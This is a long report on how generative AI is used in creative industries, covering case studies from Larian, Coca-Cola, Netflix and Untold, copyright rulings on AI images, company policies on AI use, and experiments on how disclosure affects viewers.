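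The loss of small jobs can leave average income looking healthy while many people do badly. An illustrator who does four large jobs a year at £2,500 and 20 small ones at £300 earns £16,000. If half the small jobs disappear, that income falls by £3,000, or 19%, and one extra large job would replace most of the loss. A second illustrator, who has no large clients and earns £15,000 from 50 small jobs, would lose £7,500, or half their income.

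## Cases: AI in early stages and AI in finished work

Accounts of particular projects can show what happened during the work, which job counts can't. One advertisement made largely by AI that a client paid for and broadcast disproves the claim that AI can never produce finished commercial work. A good account also shows how people made the work and what they had to correct.

Individual cases can't show how common such work is. Reporters write about famous brands and public rows, and Envato's survey showed that many creatives don't tell their clients when they use AI, so ordinary cases mostly go unreported. The people who describe these projects also have interests to protect. A studio that sells AI advertising gains by stressing speed to clients and handwork to critics, while a game studio with angry fans gains by understating its use of AI.

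### Larian gives up AI for concept art

Larian is the Belgian studio behind the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*. On 16 December 2025 Bloomberg published an interview with Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke, about the studio's next game, *Divinity*. According to Kotaku's *Larian Studios Leaning Into Generative AI Despite Internal Pushback*, Bloomberg wrote that Larian had been "pushing hard on generative AI" for slide presentations, placeholder text and concept art, against the wishes of some staff. Vincke thought that everyone was by now "more or less OK" with it, and promised that the finished game would contain nothing generated by AI. Aftermath's *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made*, published the same day, quotes Bloomberg as also writing that the technology had brought no big gains in efficiency.

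Despite the promise about the finished game, some critics argued that using AI even in the concept phase replaces human ideas, according to VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing*. A former environment artist at Larian wrote publicly that they had loved working there "until AI", as GamesRadar+'s *Baldur's Gate 3 director hits back at Divinity AI controversy* reports.

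Vincke answered within hours. He wrote that Larian had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. He said they used AI to explore references, "just like we use google and art books", and to make rough composition outlines very early on, which artists then replaced with original concept art.

An outline for composition determines far more of the picture than a reference does, though Vincke treated the two as one modest practice. If Larian's artists worked from generated outlines, the software influenced the design even though the finished art contained none of its output.

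Bloomberg reporter Jason Schreier then posted a transcript of the AI part of the interview. GamesRadar+'s *Baldur's Gate 3 and Divinity director says he's not pushing hard* quotes passages in which Vincke says that concept artists and scripters, who program a game's events, decide for themselves whether to use AI. The studio also used it for white-boxing, which means building a rough version of a level to see how it plays before anyone makes proper art. People had always had to alter the output. Vincke said that the team was trying more things, but he also said, "I don't actually think it accelerates things."

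He said this before the row began, so he was not trying to placate critics. It is only one executive's impression, and Larian has published no data on hours worked. But it goes against the process claim, because he was describing a wider search that took about as long.

Larian held a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 9 January 2026 (GameWatcher, *Larian is dropping genAI tools during concept art development*, 2026). Vincke announced that the studio would stop using generative tools while developing concept art, so that "there can be no discussion about the origin of the art". He did not say that the pictures had been poor or that they had harmed the artists' work. Larian's writing director, Adam Smith, did criticise the quality of generated text, saying that a small group had experimented with it and got results that were "3/10 at best".

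Larian kept trying AI in other departments, hoping to test more ideas in the same time. PC Gamer's *Larian swears off gen AI concept art tools* reports that Vincke also left room for generated assets in a future game, provided that Larian trained the model on data it owned. The studio therefore gave up AI for concept art but kept the option of using it in finished work, the reverse of what most people think appropriate. It lost little by this, because it had 23 concept artists and, by Vincke's account, the tools had saved no time. The decision would have been much harder for a small studio that relied on the tools for its first sketches.

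### Why concept artists find the references unhelpful

The website This Week in Videogames interviewed a dozen concept artists who had worked on everything from small independent games to the largest productions. All of them said that AI images had made their work harder, even when the images served only as references. Creative Bloq, which summarised the interviews, attributes much of the trouble to clients getting attached to the first version they see. Once clients have generated a picture, they tend to reject better ideas that don't match it. Film composers face a similar problem when editors cut a film to existing music, the director gets used to it, and the composer is asked to write something nearly the same.

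The pictures influence artists too. Jack Kirby Crosby told the site that the pictures have "an insidious way of worming their way into your head", and that breaking away from them takes extra work. An anonymous artist said that people who constantly see polished AI pictures find it hard to imagine what a sketch might become, so executives expect something that looks finished before they will judge it. Artists must then polish ideas that may be thrown away, which lengthens the early stage that AI is supposed to shorten.

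Another complaint is that a generated reference, such as an image of a coat, has no history for an artist to study. With a photograph of a real coat, the artist can go on to study its period, its tailor and the reason for its cut.

It is striking that all twelve people agreed, but the site chose whom to ask, and artists with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Their account also fits the fixation experiments. Vincke's comparison with Google is fairer than his critics allowed, because Wadinambiarachchi's participants copied nearly as much after an ordinary image search as after using Midjourney. But the same finding makes the comparison less reassuring than he intended.

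Some professionals do find such references useful. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested their ideation tool, AIdeation, with 16 professional concept designers, who rated it better for creativity and efficiency than their usual tools. Four studios then used it for a week, and two kept using it in commercial projects. The researchers were testing their own system, but the two studios' continued use suggests it helped with at least some of their work. Techdirt's *Larian Studios The Latest To Face Backlash Over Use of AI* also partly defended the studio, calling the attacks on it "divorced" from the details of how it used the software.

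Much of the disagreement probably comes from who makes the picture. The designers who tried AIdeation ran the software themselves, and Larian let its artists choose whether to use it. Several of the interviewed artists were talking about pictures that clients had sent them. Artists can freely discard pictures they made themselves, but discarding a client's picture means arguing with the person who pays them. This distinction doesn't address the objection from Crosby, who finds the images hard to forget whatever the client wants.

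### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released three AI remakes of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 advertisement with a convoy of lit-up trucks. Each ran for 60 seconds and came from a different studio, according to Marketing Brew's *Inside the making of one of Coca-Cola’s controversial holiday commercials* (2024).

One of the studios was Silverside, the AI lab of the advertising agency Pereira O'Dell. According to the agency's *Coca-Cola uses AI to Revive the Iconic 'Holidays Are Coming' Ad*, more than 40 creatives on four continents worked on the project, and there was a live choir. They rendered 10,000 frames and created 5,000 video segments. The agency says this took two months, and that a project of that size would once have taken over 12. Its founder, PJ Pereira, told the trade magazine Adweek that Silverside started in June. That was about five months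 before the launch, so the two months may cover only production. Both figures are well short of a year, but the year is the agency's estimate for a version nobody made.

Pereira also told Adweek, as reproduced in Press Kitchen's *Silverside AI in Adweek*, that AI did not allow the same "level of precision and control" in post-production. Animators had to adjust the footage to match Coca-Cola's colours, logo and the look of the trucks. Evaluators in the Human Creativity Benchmark complained of similar faults at the refinement stage.

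Making variations was the quick part. Silverside produced 110 versions within a few days, according to TheWrap's *Coca-Cola’s Latest Holidays Ad Was Created With AI* (2024). There is a practical reason to believe Pereira's claim that AI "replaces linear steps with fast-moving cycles". Animators traditionally get storyboards approved before they animate because changing a finished shot is expensive. If a new version of the shot costs little, the client can choose a direction after seeing near-finished footage, so the approval that Giulio Villa puts halfway through making a label matters less.

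Coca-Cola released AI advertisements again in November 2025, along with a making-of video. TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025) reports that five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. They wrote prompts for still images, used other models to animate the stills, and finished with "color tweaks and quick clean-up".

If each clip lasted five seconds, watching all of them once would take 97 hours, or about 19 hours for each specialist, for an advertisement of about a minute. The number of clips was about 14 times the 5,000 segments of the year before. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but they provide no evidence that better software reduced the number of attempts needed. The team seems to have made more attempts because they were easy to make, as happened with variations at Wayfair, and choosing between clips became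 a large part of the execution.

Other accounts of the 2025 campaign describe a larger team and more handwork. Jason Zada, founder of the studio Secret Level, made the main version. *Holiday Coke ad creator defends AI animation* (Fairfax, 2025) reports that he described a team of 20, hand-drawn character designs and manual animation. The five specialists may have been a different team or only part of the crew. But *Holidays Are Coming 2025*, Secret Level's page for prospective clients, describes the same film as "Built entirely with generative AI tools". That is hard to reconcile with hand-drawn character designs, unless the phrase refers only to the moving images. Zada was responding to illustrators and animators who accused the brand of replacing them, while the web page promotes the studio's method.

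Whether these films refute the capability claim depends on how strictly one reads it. A very demanding client accepted and broadcast the footage, so the tools can plainly provide the pictures in a finished advertisement. But this took animators repairing the logo, or people discarding nearly everything the software made. A file that needed no more correction than a professional's would be stronger evidence, but neither year's makers describe one.

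Coca-Cola moved away from AI-generated ads for its main US Christmas campaign this year, after a backlash against the earlier ones. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, reported on 19 November that the new "Enjoy Joy" films show family and friends at seasonal activities. The decision reflects how the public felt about the earlier ads, and there's no reason to think the software had got worse. The company still used generated advertising elsewhere. In October its Fanta brand had an AI-made Halloween film, which Foley (2026) strongly disliked in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*.

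### A collapsing building in *El Eternauta*

The Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta*, released by Netflix in 2025, used generative AI in one sequence, which shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires and is surrounded by ordinary filmed footage. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that July that the series' creative team had made the sequence with Netflix's effects specialists, and that it was the first generative AI footage in the final cut of a Netflix original. He said it took a tenth of the time that conventional effects tools would have needed, and that the conventional version would have cost more than the show could afford.

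Sarandos gave investors a ratio without the number of people, hours or corrections behind it, so outsiders cannot check how much handwork remained. Still, this case counts against the view that AI belongs at the start of a job, because the script had already settled the idea and the software was used to carry it out. The sequence also had to match the street and the light in the shots on either side, whereas a wholly generated advertisement only has to be consistent within itself.

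By this account, no effects artist lost the work, because without AI the script would have left out the collapse. That reasoning would not apply to a production that could have paid for conventional effects and chose not to.

### Untold's pictures, made after the designers have finished

In August 2026 the New York agency The Working Assembly rebranded Untold, a spoken-diary app, around what it called a bespoke AI illustration system. The pictures, one of which shows a hand reaching toward a sofa, look like small paintings with visible brushwork and muted colours. Creative Boom's *This rebrand of a voice-journalling app looks lovely* praised them but found them still clearly AI-generated on closer inspection. A reader asked why the agency hadn't simply commissioned an illustrator.

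Jolene Delisle, the agency's founder, replied in Creative Boom's *I questioned TWA's use of AI illustration in a branding project* that the pictures are meant to respond to what each user says and to change as they use the app, which a fixed library of illustrations could not do. A staff member made one illustration, and the team built a custom AI agent around it and a set of creative rules. They then spent a long time correcting the texture, lighting and composition of its images. Delisle gives no hours or head count, but says the agency was not looking for a cheaper way to get a set of illustrations.

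Her reason makes sense for the app. If the app makes a new picture for each user, no illustrator could paint them all, and no client could approve them all. But the identity also appears on street posters and in a subway advertisement, where everyone sees the same picture, so the need to respond to users doesn't explain using the system there. An illustrator could have painted those pictures. Using the system for them may have kept the campaign consistent or saved money.

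For Untold, a person made the first picture and software makes the rest, some of it presumably long after the agency has finished its work. This reverses the order at Larian, where software made a rough version and an artist made the final picture. Delisle compares Untold's system to brand guidelines, which have always let other people make new material without the original designer. She expects designers to spend less time making individual things and more on choosing inputs, setting limits and editing. But a person following guidelines can notice when a picture is wrong for the moment. With this system, any judgement about what not to show a user who has just described a bereavement has to be in the rules already.

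### Paid to repair AI images

TechSpot, drawing on interviews by NBC News, describes Lisa Carstens, a freelance graphic designer in Spain whose clients bring her AI-generated logos to repair. The logos have jagged lines and unreadable text, and they pixelate when enlarged. Some need only small changes, but she has to redraw others completely by hand in the same style, which she says can take longer than designing a logo from scratch.

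Copying a generated logo can be more work than designing a new one. A designer starting fresh can choose shapes that are easy to draw cleanly and that work at any size, but one copying a generated logo has to find a construction for curves that were generated without one, while the client compares the result with a picture they already like. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, also finds that fixing AI art is often more work than starting from a blank canvas. Many of his clients still expect a lower rate because they have already spent money on the software.

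Lower fees and longer hours together reduce a designer's hourly pay. Suppose a new logo pays $500 and takes 10 hours, or $50 an hour. If repairing an AI-generated one pays $300 and takes 12 hours, the designer earns $25 an hour, half as much for work that is no easier. The Association of Illustrators' figures on redrawing suggest that such requests have become common, and designers short of other work accept them. Creative Bloq quotes a Reddit user, an artist at a low-cost animation studio in Southeast Asia, who said that half the work on one project was making a client's AI-generated material look less obviously AI.

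The senior concept artist Miguel Nogueira repairs a different kind of fault. In *Should You Hire an AI Artist or a Concept Artist?*, he describes a client who wanted a detective for a bleak science-fiction world and had a generated character with correct lighting and anatomy. The client was unhappy because the figure looked like a superhero, but couldn't identify the reason.

Nogueira painted over the picture, removing ornaments and pouches that served no purpose and trimming a moustache that didn't suit the character. Nogueira also changed the blue patches on the jacket to grey and moved the tools from the belt into a coat cut for the man's job. In another picture, a plaza for a rich utopia, the bridges led nowhere and parts of the architecture would have been dangerous to build. About a third of Nogueira's clients had tried AI before asking for help.

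The detective was rendered well but the idea was wrong, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argue in *Dream Machine*, a book about the creative industries, that technical skill is becoming a utility, since a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now approach the surface quality a full studio achieved in 2020. They think this leaves taste and intent to sell. The detective supports their argument, but Carstens's logos don't, because there the client was content with the idea and needed someone who could draw a clean curve.

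Repair work also gives a one-sided view of how often the software fails. A shop owner whose generated logo was good enough never calls Carstens, so Carstens's repair requests don't give a failure rate. Nogueira's one in three covers only people who hired a concept artist, not those who kept the AI picture. Nogueira was also advertising for clients. Still, the repairs show faults that mattered enough for someone to pay to remove them, which is a stricter test than asking a panel for a rating. The painted-over detective also led the client to consider Nogueira for the job of leading its art team.

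### The cases by stage

| Case | Where the software worked | Capability claim | Process claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larian | Ideation, including outlines for composition | Barely tested, since Larian never meant to ship generated art | Weakened: more exploration, no clear gain in speed |
| Clients' generated references | Ideation, before the artist starts | Supported: a person still makes the final art | Contradicted: the artist has less freedom to find the idea |
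| Nogueira's detective | Concept art | Weakened on ideas: well rendered, badly conceived | Contradicted: the artist starts from someone else's finished-looking picture |
| Coca-Cola, 2024 and 2025 | Most of the job, with people selecting and correcting | Contradicted if it means "never"; supported if it means "not without much correction" | Contradicted: selection grows, and near-finished footage arrives early |
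| *El Eternauta* | Execution of one sequence | Contradicted for that sequence | Contradicted: the time saved was in the late stage |
| Untold | Execution, from a person's picture and rules | Contradicted for an app and its posters | Contradicted: designers no longer make each picture |
| Carstens's logos | The whole job, by the client | Supported: the files were unusable | Contradicted: the designer repairs where she used to design |

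The last column is less decisive than it looks, because the press rarely covers an illustrator who uses AI to collect photographs and then draws the label as usual. Giulio Villa's beer labels are made almost exactly this way, and they are the best case for the process claim. There may be thousands like them. This gap in coverage affects the capability column less, because one finished piece is enough to show that something can be done.

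## Audiences, clients and copyright: other limits on AI in finished work

One of the Belgian game developers Daneels interviewed refused to use AI pictures that a client would have accepted as finished art. Larian stopped using generated concept art without saying that the pictures were bad. The next few models may end the present division of labour if AI is kept out of finished work because it isn't good enough. Better pictures may change little if the reason is that clients can't own the result, companies forbid it or customers object.

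### Why a prompt does not make someone an author

American copyright protects the way someone has expressed an idea, not the idea. A brewery that asks for a heron in reeds has supplied an idea. The illustrator who draws the heron is the drawing's author, and the brewery needs a contract to get the rights. Even very detailed instructions don't make the client an author. In a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, a US appeals court held that the commissioning organisation's suggestions and directions were only ideas, even though it had thought of the piece.

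The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this reasoning to image generators. In the Office's view, a person who types a prompt is in much the same position as the brewery. The software can't hold the copyright either, because an author has to be human, so nobody holds copyright in the picture.

The Office illustrated the point with a prompt for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Google's Gemini produced an image that included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" requested. Gemini also filled in details the prompt hadn't specified, such as the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and put the newspaper in a human hand. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. The Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over how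 the software expresses an idea.

Working longer on the prompt doesn't change this, because copyright protects original expression regardless of effort. The Office compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice. Picking the best result doesn't make someone its author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that a person who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, hasn't painted it. By this reasoning, Bennett Miller's selection of 20 images out of 100,000 would not in itself make him the author of any of them.

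The US Copyright Office looks at how much control a person has over the making of a work, and a little chance doesn't rule out authorship. Photographers also leave much to a machine, but the US Supreme Court accepted photographs as works of authorship in 1884 because the photographer in that case had posed the sitter and chosen the costume and draperies. Some people who wrote to the Office mentioned Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land. The Office answers that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body.

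Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a prompt detailed enough for the picture to reflect the user's own conception should count. The Office limited its conclusion to the technology generally available in January 2025, and said that tools giving users more control might call for a different conclusion.

### What people can protect

An artist who looks at AI-generated pictures for ideas and then makes a separate piece keeps full copyright in that piece. The Copyright Office says this explicitly about using AI for brainstorming. Copyright therefore gives clients a reason to limit AI to the ideas stage, however good it becomes at later stages.

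Copyright can protect a finished piece that contains AI material, but the AI material limits what the protection covers. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing out of it and used software to turn the drawing into a realistic image. The US Copyright Office registered the image, but only for the parts of the hand drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. The claim did not cover the realistic lips or the lighting.

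Copyright can also protect a creative arrangement. For a comic book with Midjourney pictures, the Office accepted copyright in the human-written text and in the choice and placement of pictures and words, but not in the individual pictures. A film with generated effects or backgrounds has copyright as a whole, even if those elements have none on their own. The problem is therefore much smaller for Netflix than for someone selling a single illustration.

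Editing a generated picture may also be enough. The Office discusses a Midjourney tool that regenerates a region the user marks, and says such tools can let people control individual elements in a way that prompts alone don't. Whether the edits are creative enough depends on the case. Anyone who registers a work with more than a trivial amount of AI material has to disclose it and describe their own contribution.

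### One heron logo, made four ways

Suppose the brewery now wants a logo, a heron in a circle with the company's name below. Applying the Office's principles gives roughly these results:

| How the brewery gets the logo | What copyright probably covers in the US |
|---|---|
| Someone at the brewery types a request and picks one of 40 results | Nothing |
| A designer traces the chosen result exactly, as clean vector shapes | Nothing, since an exact copy adds no expression of the designer's |
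| A designer redraws it with a folded neck, different wings and new reeds | The designer's changes, but not the generated heron underneath |
| A designer sketches the heron and software renders the sketch | Whatever is still recognisable from the sketch |

The second row applies to clients who bring AI logos to designers like Carstens for repair. They often want the same picture with clean lines, so they may pay for a day or two of skilled work and still have no copyright in the result. A client who lets the designer change the idea, as Nogueira did with the detective's coat, gets something it can own.

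In the third row, a rival that found the original generated heron could copy it freely, but could not copy the folded neck. The brewery would have to show which parts came from the designer, so the designer should keep the intermediate files. The logo's arrangement is unlikely to qualify for protection, because the Office generally won't register a combination of only two or three elements, and this logo has only a bird, a circle and a name. A comic book with hundreds of pictures and captions has a much stronger claim to protection for its arrangement.

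Trademark law fills part of the gap, because it protects a logo as a sign of who made the product, regardless of who or what drew it. The brewery could probably stop another brewer from putting a similar heron on its bottles, but it would have much more trouble stopping a company that prints the bird on posters.

Having no copyright matters little for a short-lived social media post, but a great deal for a game character that the owner hopes to license for toys and sequels. Copyright therefore gives the most protection to artists in the part of the trade where demand has already held up best, and the least to those who relied on small jobs.

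Copyright law gives the client a reason to involve a person, but it doesn't guarantee that person much work. The US Supreme Court has said that the level of creativity copyright requires is "extremely low", so the designer's changes to the heron might take an afternoon.

### What the courts have decided

The courts have so far settled only the easiest copyright question, which is whether a picture made by software alone can be registered. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his software had made on its own. A federal court ruled against him in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but it is not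 a Supreme Court precedent. Because Thaler disclaimed any creative role, the case doesn't settle whether a person who works hard on the prompts can claim copyright.

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Copyright Office asked him to exclude the Midjourney elements from his copyright claim and rejected the application when he refused. Allen sued. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* summarises his argument that his more than 600 prompts amply meet the standard of originality, and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal. Law360's page tracking the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June.

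Allen would have had a better chance of getting copyright in Beijing. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court considered an image a man had made with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Like American courts, it held that an author must be human, but it found that his choice of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed his own intellectual achievement, and it recognised him as the author. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. The Beijing court treated prompting as a way of making a picture, whereas the US Copyright Office treats it as a way of asking for one. A brand that sells in both countries could therefore own the copyright in a generated image in China but not in the United States.

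Clients also worry that a generated picture might infringe someone else's copyright. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his art. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, he hadn't shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work. The headline suggests that the dismissal may not be final. The same similarity test applies to covers painted by people, so on this point a publisher takes the same kind of risk with a generator as with an illustrator, although it can ask only the illustrator what they were looking at.

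### Netflix: temporary material and written approval

In August 2025, Netflix published guidance for production partners that sets five conditions for using generative AI. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reprints them. The results must not copy protected material. The tools must not store production data or train on it, and should run in a secure business environment where possible. AI must not replace performers or union-covered work without consent. Generated material must also be "temporary and not part of the final deliverables".

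A partner who meets all five conditions may only need to tell its Netflix contact. Anyone who can't must ask for guidance. Partners need written approval to use AI for final deliverables, main characters, key visual elements or fictional settings central to the story. Netflix's example is generating a second killer doll for *Squid Game*. Cineuropa's *Netflix unveils guidelines for the use of generative AI in content production* lists moodboards as a typical permitted use. Cartoon Brew also lists concept sketches, background signs and incidental posters as low-risk, though TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* adds that partners should give early notice of anything that will appear on screen, even in the background.

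Netflix often gives permission, although on paper its policy is very close to the usual view that AI is for ideas and people do the finished work. It told investors in July 2026 that productions had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in the first half of the year (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). Most of that use was in post-production, the last stage, and included enlarged crowds, historical battles and establishing shots.

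The documentary series *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of what co-chief executive Ted Sarandos called AI-enhanced footage. He said it took half the time and half the money of other methods, and that productions would often have cut such shots otherwise. As with *El Eternauta*, outsiders can't check the comparison, and "enhanced" may cover anything from a generated battle to a few extra soldiers behind real actors. Still, the number of titles suggests that the software can do finished work.

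Netflix has a strong motive to use AI in finished work. Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) reports that it may spend up to $20 billion on content this year, up from $17.1 billion in 2025. It has been more careful about animation, where the drawing is the product. None of the titles it named was animated, and it said that Netflix Animation Studios films would keep using traditional techniques, but it is building a separate unit to experiment with AI animation.

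### Steam and a games publisher

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, asks developers to describe their use of AI before a game goes on sale, and customers see a notice on the game's page. An older version of the *Content Survey* from Valve, Steam's owner, covered any art, code or sound that developers made with the help of AI during development. Read literally, that could include concept art that nobody outside the studio would see.

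Valve narrowed the rule in January 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to disclose pre-generated AI content only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes Valve as saying that efficiency gains from AI tools are "not the focus". A rough AI composition that an artist replaces, as at Larian, would probably not need disclosure now. A separate rule requires developers to describe their safeguards against illegal material if the software generates content during play.

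The notice hasn't stopped developers from using AI in the games they sell. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports a July 2025 analysis that found nearly 8,000 titles disclosing generative AI, up from about 1,000 in 2024. Some of the rise may come from developers getting used to a form that was new in 2024. Valve relies largely on developers to disclose honestly, so the real number is probably higher.

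Some publishers go further than either company. In 2023, Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering* and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, told *Magic* artists not to use generative AI for final products. That same year, after readers spotted AI-enhanced pictures in a *Dungeons & Dragons* book, it told that game's artists not to use the tools at any stage of making art.

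| Rule | Ideation | Mockup | Finished piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2025 | Usually allowed once the partner tells Netflix | Usually allowed if temporary | Written approval |
| Steam, since January 2026 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Disclosure if players or shoppers will see it |
| *Magic: The Gathering*, 2023 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Forbidden |
| *Dungeons & Dragons*, 2023 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

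A rule like the one for *Magic* can keep AI out of final art for reasons unrelated to quality, so counting finished pieces made without AI would make the software look weaker than it is. Such rules are also hard to enforce. In January 2024 Wizards defended a *Magic* marketing picture as made by people, then admitted that it contained AI elements, which apparently came from ordinary design software. Enforcement was easier when generators were separate programs. An illustrator who uses Photoshop's AI tools to fill in a strip of background may now break a client's rule without noticing.

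### How viewers respond

Public reaction to Coca-Cola's advertisements suggests that people dislike AI images, but those who write angry comments may not be typical. Experiments can separate people's reaction to a picture from their reaction to knowing how it was made.

*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose), the NYU Stern research mentioned earlier, used laboratory experiments and a field test with real online ads to compare ads made by human experts, expert-made ads modified by AI, and ads generated entirely by AI. The fully generated ads had a click-through rate about 19% higher than the human-made ones. The modified ads did no better than the originals.

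This contradicts the usual advice to let people have the idea and use the software to polish it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the software does better with fewer constraints, since an AI that modifies an ad has to work within someone else's composition. They found that the generated ads did better still when the AI also designed the product's packaging. Giving the AI that freedom could bring a client more clicks, but most briefs rule it out because an ad has to show the package on the shelf.

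Telling people that the ads were made with AI removed the advantage. Lee and colleagues found that disclosure reduced the ads' effectiveness by about 31.5%. Suppose a human-made ad gets 100 clicks and an unlabelled AI ad gets 119. If the whole reduction were in clicks, the labelled AI ad would get about 82. Even a 16% reduction would cancel the gain.

Other experiments have changed only the label on a picture. For *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made paintings, each labelled at random as the work of a person or an AI. People rated the paintings labelled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, depth and worth. A second study found the same, and suggested that this is partly because of the story and effort people imagine behind a picture.

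Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people and also found that an AI label lowered the value people put on art. This happened even when people couldn't tell the pictures from human work, or thought a person and an AI had made the picture together. The finding about joint work matters to illustrators who use the tools for part of a job, because an honest "made with the help of AI" may cause much of the drop in value that "made by AI" would.

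These were judgements of art, and someone choosing a beer may care less about who made its artwork. The labels were also prominent, whereas a notice far down a game's store page is easy to miss. The ad experiment is closer to commercial practice, but a click is a small commitment, and a higher click rate doesn't show how a year of generated ads affects a brand. None of these studies measures how people react when they learn later that a company didn't disclose its use of AI.

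### Which limits would a better model remove?

A better model would remove most of the remaining technical gaps, so people could no longer object that finished AI work always looks wrong. Close inspection would no longer reveal that Untold's pictures were made with AI, for example. This could make labels more important. When viewers can spot an AI picture, they mark it down for both its quality and its origin. If they couldn't spot it, they would learn its origin only through disclosure, so whether they marked it down for being AI would depend on whether the rules required disclosure and whether clients complied. In the Envato survey, many AI users didn't tell their own clients, which gives little reason to expect that clients would comply.

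The label penalty may also shrink as people get used to the tools. In the second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, people who felt more positive about AI marked down AI-labelled paintings less for depth and worth. But public attitudes can also become less favourable, as Coca-Cola's retreat from AI in its main US Christmas ads this year suggests.

The effect of better AI tools on copyright depends on how they improve. An editing tool that follows a hand sketch closely, or changes exactly the feather the designer points to, puts more of the designer's own expression into the picture, so copyright can cover more of it. A generator that produces a superb logo from four vague words leaves the user with a weaker claim than before. In 2025 the Copyright Office warned that software that rewrites people's prompts may reduce their control. Makers of image models are working on both kinds of improvement.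 Sketching first and rendering afterwards would best protect the client's rights.

Company rules are the least stable of these limits. Netflix has readily approved AI work that its rules seem to ban when the work was cheaper and good enough, and Valve has stopped asking about tools that players never see. Larian became stricter because its fans objected, but a company that was saving half its costs would find it harder to give in to the same objection.

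A person is likely to stay involved in the finished work, even if the software could do it all, when the client needs to own the picture for years or sells to people who care who drew it. Quality is almost the only limit on using the software for a picture that lasts a week and carries no label.
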